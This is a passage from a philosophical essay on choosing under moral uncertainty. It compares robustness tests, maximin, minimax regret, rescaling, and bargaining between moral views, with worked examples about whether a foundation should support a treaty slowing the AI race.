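The unilateralist's curse is also a problem for the robustness requirement. Bostrom and colleagues show that it arises in reverse when any one person can block a good project, as with treaties that every signatory must ratify and the vetoes of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. If a treaty's true value is +1 and five people can each veto it, there is a 58% chance that at least one of them will wrongly do so. This figure doesn't apply directly to moral views, which are not noisy measurements of the same quantity. But a planner who suspects that some plausible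 views are mistaken, and still gives each of them a veto, lets the most pessimistic view determine the outcome.

History gives some grounds for doubting the principle of conformity. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, though most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, presses this point against Bostrom and colleagues, who concede that it's unclear whether universal conformity would have done good overall but reply that we may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than their failures. The historical record also can't include a case in which one person's mistake killed everybody, so it is a poor guide to launching superintelligence.

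### Attachment to what exists

Besides worrying about error and cost, a planner might simply care about what already exists. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends a bias in favour of keeping valuable things, even when something more valuable could replace them. Nebel illustrates the idea with the Book of Job, in which God lets Satan kill Job's children and later gives him ten more. Job has reason to regret the exchange, even if the new children are just as wonderful. Nebel argues that a preference for the status quo can therefore be fully rational, justified by our reason to preserve the particular valuable things that exist rather than by the mere fact that they are the status quo.

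This reason has limits. Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of the book containing Cohen's essay, expresses the bias as an extra weight for whatever exists. We should replace *x* with *y* only if

value of *y* − value of *x* > extra weight for *x*.

Suppose a university is worth 100 units, plus an extra 20 because it already exists. We should keep it if a replacement would be worth 115, but not if the replacement would be worth 130.

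Nebel uses this idea as a partial answer to the reversal test. Someone who opposes both raising and lowering human intelligence might say that either change would damage our existing ways of life. Someone who opposes changing the pace of AI would find this harder to argue, because AI progress at today's pace may itself transform those ways of life. Nebel acknowledges that keeping the status quo sometimes destroys something valuable that we could save only by departing from it. Bader likewise reports that Cohen's conservatism can require us to actively preserve something as well as refrain from destroying it. If the AI race threatens professions, democratic institutions or humanity itself, a conservative of this kind has a reason to restrain it, by law if necessary.

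If an opponent of delay says that a civilisation of AI systems might be as valuable as ours, she can also reply that it would still be a replacement. Samuel Scheffler argues in one of the University of Oxford's *2015 Uehiro Lectures* (2015) that a conservative disposition strongly supports concern for the survival and flourishing of our successors. A conservative could still welcome AI systems that lived alongside people.

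But sick people are also part of the existing value that conservatives want to preserve, and medicine from AI might save them. In *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, Nebel (2021) proposes a version of conservatism that protects valuable beings whose lives can go well or badly, out of concern for their good. On this version, a dying patient has a strong claim to preservation. Two conservatives can therefore disagree about a pause if one expects the AI race to save most people alive today and the other expects it to kill them.

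What Cohen's principle gives us reason to preserve also depends on timing. In the same article, Nebel imagines that All Souls, an Oxford college that Cohen wanted to preserve, becomes a Christian rock record label, and that someone could immediately change it back. Under Cohen's principle, we have some reason to preserve the record label, provided it has value of its own, and no reason to restore the college. Likewise, once AI had transformed society, the principle would give us reason to preserve the new society. A planner who relies on it to defend our present way of life therefore has to act before the change and cannot wait for the moral views to agree.

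### A default that requires intervention

A planner who thinks these arguments justify a veto would have to make the present state her baseline and apply the robustness requirement to the race. The constraint view from the earlier example would then block the race, so she would have to support stopping it. But a single view could also block a safe medical system that all the others favored, which is as hard to defend as letting a single view block a treaty.

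A planner can give option value, transition costs and attachment to what exists limited weight when she scores each option. They count against a treaty that would be difficult to set up or end, and in favour of one that would gain useful time or protect something valuable from the race. The unilateralist's curse is still a reason to act with others. The planner can't use the strong precautionary principle, because it forbids both the race and the treaty.

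## Robustness tests that give inaction no special place

A planner can ask for agreement among moral views without exempting inaction from the test. She lists doing nothing alongside the treaty and her other options, then asks of each one whether the views agree that she could do better.

### A symmetric test

The simplest rule of this kind rejects an option only if every view ranks some other option above it. In the four-view example, every view prefers standards work to no intervention, so the foundation rejects the option of not intervening. The treaty survives because three views rank it first, and standards work survives because the existing-people view ranks it first.

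The "other option" has to be the same one for every view, or the test would reject good compromises. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) imagine a flooding mine with giraffes trapped in one shaft and canaries in the other. A rescuer can block one shaft, which saves the animals in it and drowns the others. If she blocks neither, some of each survive. She is torn between a view that counts all the animals equally and one that counts a canary as a quarter of a giraffe. Saving the giraffes scores 10 on both views. Saving the canaries scores 20 on the first view and 5 on the second, and blocking neither shaft scores 16 and 8.

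Each view ranks another option above blocking neither shaft, but no single option beats it on both. Doing nothing is a sensible compromise here, and the symmetric test can keep inaction when it scores well enough on both views. If blocking neither had scored only 14 and 7, a coin toss between the two rescues would have beaten it on both views, with averages of 15 and 7.5. A careful planner therefore also considers lotteries.

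The test depends on a complete list of options. If the foundation left out standards work and compared only the treaty with no intervention, the views would disagree and both options would pass. The symmetric test doesn't exempt inaction, and complete inaction will seldom pass because a planner can usually find something small and harmless to do. But the test doesn't require ambition, so doing almost nothing will often pass, as standards work does by scoring one point on each view.

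### Inaction among options that nobody can rank

Anthony DiGiovanni has written at length about what to do when options can't be compared. In a 2026 forum post titled *Cluelessness*, like Greaves's paper, he argues that impartial concern for everyone gives people no justification for preferring any action to any other. To justify a preference on those grounds, they would need to expect that an ideal version of themselves, able to add up all the consequences, would find one action better. He thinks they understand the possible consequences too roughly to expect this, partly because they haven't thought of many of the ways the far future could go.

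This conclusion applies to inaction too. A person who cannot say that research on controlling AI has better total consequences than doing nothing cannot say that doing nothing has better consequences either, so she needs some other reason to do nothing. DiGiovanni thinks other reasons, such as rules against dishonesty and the virtue of compassion, can still guide a person who is clueless about total consequences.

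His argument is about uncertain facts under a single set of values, but the same reasoning applies when moral views disagree. The four views together give no ranking between the treaty and no intervention, so the foundation has no more reason to stay out than to sign. They also give no ranking between the treaty and standards work, so a planner who looks only for interventions that beat the baseline may overlook better ones.

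One objection is that we always have to choose something, so we must be able to compare our options. DiGiovanni replies that having to choose doesn't give us an impartial reason for what we choose. He is right, but a planner facing a deadline will still want advice.

His argument is also controversial. In August 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum held a competition for critiques of it, which attracted 76 essays (Aldred and Tremlett 2026, *Results*). The judges, who included DiGiovanni, did not award the largest prize, of up to $50,000. *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* (Vinding 2026), which shared second place, questions the rule that an action is better only if it does better on every plausible set of probabilities. Vinding doubts that this rule can be the only standard, because the line between plausible and implausible probabilities is vague.

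The line between plausible and implausible moral views is at least as vague. A treaty opposed by only one borderline view has more support than a treaty opposed by half of the most plausible views. Neither the symmetric test nor the robustness requirement distinguishes between these cases.

### Comparing worst cases

A planner who wants a definite answer can use the maximin rule and choose the option whose lowest score is highest. Gilboa and colleagues used this rule to rank the options that unanimity had left unranked. Relative to no intervention, the lowest scores are 0 for no intervention, −5 for the treaty and +1 for standards work, so the planner would choose standards work.

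Now suppose the treaty is in force and the foundation measures gains and losses from that starting point. The treaty scores 0 on every view, while the lowest scores are −60 for no intervention and −59 for standards work, so maximin picks the treaty. The result changes only because the zero point has moved, since each view still compares the options in the same way.

Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, distinguish two kinds of comparison between views that explain this. With a level comparison, a planner can tell whether one view rates an option as highly as another view rates the same option or a different one. With a unit comparison, she can tell whether a difference between options on one view is larger than a difference on another. Maximin needs level comparisons, but the foundation has only gains and losses from a starting point, and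 changing that starting point shifts the levels by a different amount on each view. If it knew how good every option was in absolute terms, on a scale that all four views shared, it could use maximin without a baseline.

Maximin also ignores how probable the views are. Szabo and colleagues imagine a firefighting robot that can enter only one of two rooms. On a utilitarian view, the left room scores −1 and the right room −2. On a view with a strict duty to rescue anyone in immediate danger, the left room scores −10,000 and the right room −1,000. Under maximin, the robot enters the right room, however improbable the strict view is. Under a weighted average, it enters the left room if the strict view's probability is below about 1 in 9,000.

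Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2020) show in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* that a planner who follows unanimity where it exists, and maximin elsewhere, may also change her mind predictably. Their example concerns climate sensitivity, the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide would eventually cause. Experts agree on a one-third chance that it is low, but they don't know how the other two-thirds divides between medium and high. Suppose policy A works if sensitivity is medium or high, and policy B works if it is low or high.

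Policy A has a two-thirds chance of working whatever the division is, while B's chance could be as low as one third, so the planner chooses A. If research then rules out high sensitivity, A's chance could be zero, while B's is still at least one third, so she switches to B. If research shows instead that sensitivity is high, both policies work. Whatever she learns, then, she will not prefer the policy she chose. This problem would matter in AI strategy, where planners expect to learn a great deal within a few years. Bastianello and colleagues remove it by adding experts whose opinions combine parts of the existing ones, but unanimity becomes rarer with more experts.

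### Smallest regret

Another rule is minimax regret. An option's regret on a given view is how much worse it is than the best option on that view. For example, the treaty is 6 points worse than standards work on the existing-people view, so its regret there is 6. The planner picks the option whose largest regret across the views is smallest.

| Option | Long-run view | Existing-people view | Suffering-focused view | Constraint view | Largest regret |
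|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 60 | 1 | 10 | 20 | 60 |
| Treaty | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Standards work | 59 | 0 | 9 | 19 | 59 |

The foundation picks the treaty by a wide margin. It would make the same choice if the treaty were already in force, because moving the zero point shifts all of a view's scores equally and leaves the differences between them unchanged. Minimax regret therefore needs no baseline, and it counts both what the foundation gives up by staying out of the race and the harm it might do by intervening.

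But this rule depends on how units compare across the views. If the scores on the existing-people view counted ten times as much, the treaty's largest regret would be 60, and standards work would win with 59. Someone who thinks the lives lost to delay matter that much more than the example assumes has a reason to reject the treaty, but she has to argue for that exchange rate between the views. Under the robustness requirement, by contrast, the treaty fails at any exchange rate.

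Adding an option that the foundation would reject can also change its choice. Suppose the list also included a crash programme to build superintelligence, which scores −100 on the long-run view, +70 on the existing-people view, 0 on the suffering-focused view and −30 on the constraint view. Its largest regret is 160, so the foundation won't choose it. But the treaty is now 75 points worse than the best option on the existing-people view, while the largest regret of standards work is 69. The foundation would therefore switch from the treaty to standards work.

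### Putting every view on the same scale

To avoid choosing an exchange rate, a planner can stretch or shrink each view's scores so that its worst option scores 0 and its best scores 1:

rescaled score = (score − lowest score) ÷ (highest score − lowest score).

With the original three options, the largest regret is then 1 for no intervention, 1 for the treaty and 0.98 for standards work, so standards work narrowly wins. The treaty's largest regret is 1 because the treaty ranks last on the existing-people view. It would still be 1 if the treaty scored −0.01 on that view instead of −5.

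Baker defends rescaling by appeal to a principle of equal say, that equally probable views should have equal influence. Baker also gives the main objection. Suppose a woman is torn between Peter Singer's view that we should give up a great deal to help strangers and Dudeism, a religion modelled on a character in *The Big Lebowski* that advises people to take it easy. If the two have equal say, taking it easy gets as much weight as saving lives. Most of us would want her to do much more for strangers than that, because so much more is at stake on Singer's view.

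Rescaling also makes the answer depend on options that nobody wants. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) imagine a grant-maker who is unsure whether animals matter morally. He can fund cash transfers to poor people, leaflets promoting veganism, or the eradication of a disease that harms people and some animals. These score 10, 20 and 15 if animals matter, and 10, 0 and 9 if only humans do. If he gives the two views equal weight and adds up the rescaled scores, eradicating the disease scores highest at 1.4, while the other two score 1 each.

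Then a fourth applicant proposes to study migraine by injecting rats with randomly chosen chemicals, which scores −50 if animals matter and 0 if only humans do. The −50 stretches the scale on the view that counts animals, so the differences between the other applications shrink. The totals are now 1.86 for cash transfers and 1.83 for eradicating the disease, and the grant-maker changes his decision.

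Before rescaling, he can prevent this by removing any option that another option beats on every view. In the four-view example, the foundation would have to remove the option of not intervening. The treaty and standards work would then tie, each with a largest regret of 1. So standards work had won only because not intervening, which all four views rank below standards work, set the bottom of the scale on three of them.

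The rules disagree because they use different information about the views. If the foundation can compare how much is at stake on each view, minimax regret gives it a good reason to prefer the treaty. If it can't, the narrow win for standards work is no evidence that this option is better.

### Bargaining between moral views

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt explore a method that needs neither levels nor units. They treat moral views as if they were people negotiating over what to do, and apply a solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed for bargaining. The planner chooses the option, or the lottery over options, that maximises

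(gain on view 1)^*p₁* × (gain on view 2)^*p₂* × …

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the probabilities of the views, and a gain is how much better an option is than the disagreement point, the outcome if talks fail. Multiplying all the scores on one view by ten would raise the product by the same factor for every option, so the choice would stay the same.

When people bargain, the disagreement point, which is what happens if they fail to agree, is usually a fact about the world. If wage talks fail, for example, the workers may strike. But moral views do not actually negotiate, so the planner has to choose the disagreement point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest several possibilities. Each view might get the worst available option by its own standards. One view, picked at random with a chance equal to its probability, might determine the outcome. Or the disagreement point might be something outside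 the negotiation, such as doing nothing.

This choice brings the baseline back. A deal can succeed only if no view does worse under it than at the disagreement point, and a view that would gain little from a deal has a strong bargaining position. If the four views in the example are equally probable and the foundation may use lotteries, Nash's solution gives these results:

| Outcome if talks fail | Chance of the treaty | Chance of standards work |
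|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 11% | 89% |
| The worst option for each view | 74% | 26% |
| A view chosen at random decides | 75% | 25% |
| The treaty, already in force | 100% | 0% |

The top and bottom rows show a milder form of the robustness requirement's bias. When failure to agree means no intervention, supporters of the existing-people view lose little by it and can insist on standards work. When it means keeping the treaty, supporters of the other three views have no reason to give the treaty up. The two middle rows treat the options more evenly and favour the treaty, because it ranks first on three of the four views.

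Kaczmarek and colleagues choose a disagreement point based on ownership. They model each moral view as a bargainer that controls a share of the planner's money in proportion to its probability, and can spend that share as it likes or make deals with the others. In their example, a donor is equally torn between a view on which she should bring more happy people into existence and one on which creating people is gravely wrong. If each view spends its half separately, one funds fertility treatment, the other funds contraception, and the effects cancel out. Both views prefer malaria nets to that outcome, so they agree to spend everything on nets. A foundation that spent half its budget on speeding up AI and half on slowing it down would waste its money in the same way, and might find a similar deal.

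When the planner can't divide an option, a lottery determines which view decides. In the flooding mine, the lottery is a coin toss between the two rescues, worth an average of 15 to one view and 7.5 to the other. Blocking neither shaft is worth 16 and 8, which is better for both views, so it replaces the coin toss. In the four-view example, no deal is better than the lottery for every view, so the treaty still has a 75% chance of being chosen.

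Many people would dislike leaving a treaty to chance. Kaczmarek and colleagues offer a version in which the planner picks the option with the highest probability, which here would be the treaty. If the disagreement point were no intervention, the planner would instead pick standards work.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also identify what they call the problem of small worlds. Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give a million dollars either to homeless people or to reducing extinction risk. She has equal credence in a utilitarian view, which gives much more weight to the donation, and a common-sense view, which gives much more weight to the killing. If she settles each choice by a separate bargain between the views, she should toss a coin both times. If she settles both choices in a single bargain, each view prevails on the choice to which it gives more weight, so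 she should let the two die and spend the money on reducing extinction risk.

The result of bargaining thus depends on how Jenny divides up her decisions. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that she should consider all the plans she can decide on now, which would include both of these choices. This sensible advice suggests that the foundation should consider the treaty alongside its other projects, but it is less clear how many future choices a government could settle at once. In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of the weighted average. In the published version, which Kaczmarek and colleagues quote, they found it neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior.

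### What a default can settle

A defender of the robustness requirement can object that the symmetric test often fails to single out one option. It leaves the foundation to choose between the treaty and standards work, and each extra view makes options harder to reject, because an option survives if even one view ranks it above each of its rivals. A planner who consults ten views may find that nearly every option passes, whereas under the robustness requirement she can always fall back on the baseline.

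This complaint has a stronger version, in which the foundation is already doing standards work and someone offers it the treaty instead. The views don't settle which is better, so it accepts. Later it gets a chance to abandon the treaty and do nothing. The views don't settle that choice either, so it accepts again. It ends up doing nothing, which every view ranks below the standards work it started with. Under the inertia assumption, it would have refused the treaty and avoided this loss.

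This is a good reason not to drift between options that the views can't rank. Keeping to a plan protects the foundation, but the plan might be a treaty, so this gives no reason to make non-intervention the default. The foundation could also remember which options it has given up and refuse any that every view ranks below one of them. DiGiovanni defends incomparability in a similar way. The argument that incomparability exposes people to such losses assumes that they must ignore their earlier choices when making later ones, and he finds this assumption much less plausible than his own premises.

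The symmetric test also decides more when a planner compares whole plans. Suppose the foundation can afford any combination of the treaty, standards work and the medical research from the earlier example, and that their scores add up. It then has eight possible plans, including doing nothing. Five of them fail, because in each case another plan does better on every view. Three survive:

| Plan | Long-run view | Existing-people view | Suffering-focused view | Constraint view |
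|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty and standards work | +61 | −4 | +11 | +21 |
| Standards work and medical research | +1 | +7 | +1 | −1 |
| All three | +61 | +2 | +11 | +19 |

All the surviving plans include standards work, so the foundation can begin that at once. It still has to decide about the treaty and the medical research, which requires weighing the views against each other. If it compares the three plans by their largest regret, it should do all three projects, because that plan has the smallest figure, at 5, compared with 11 for leaving out the medical research and 60 for leaving out the treaty.
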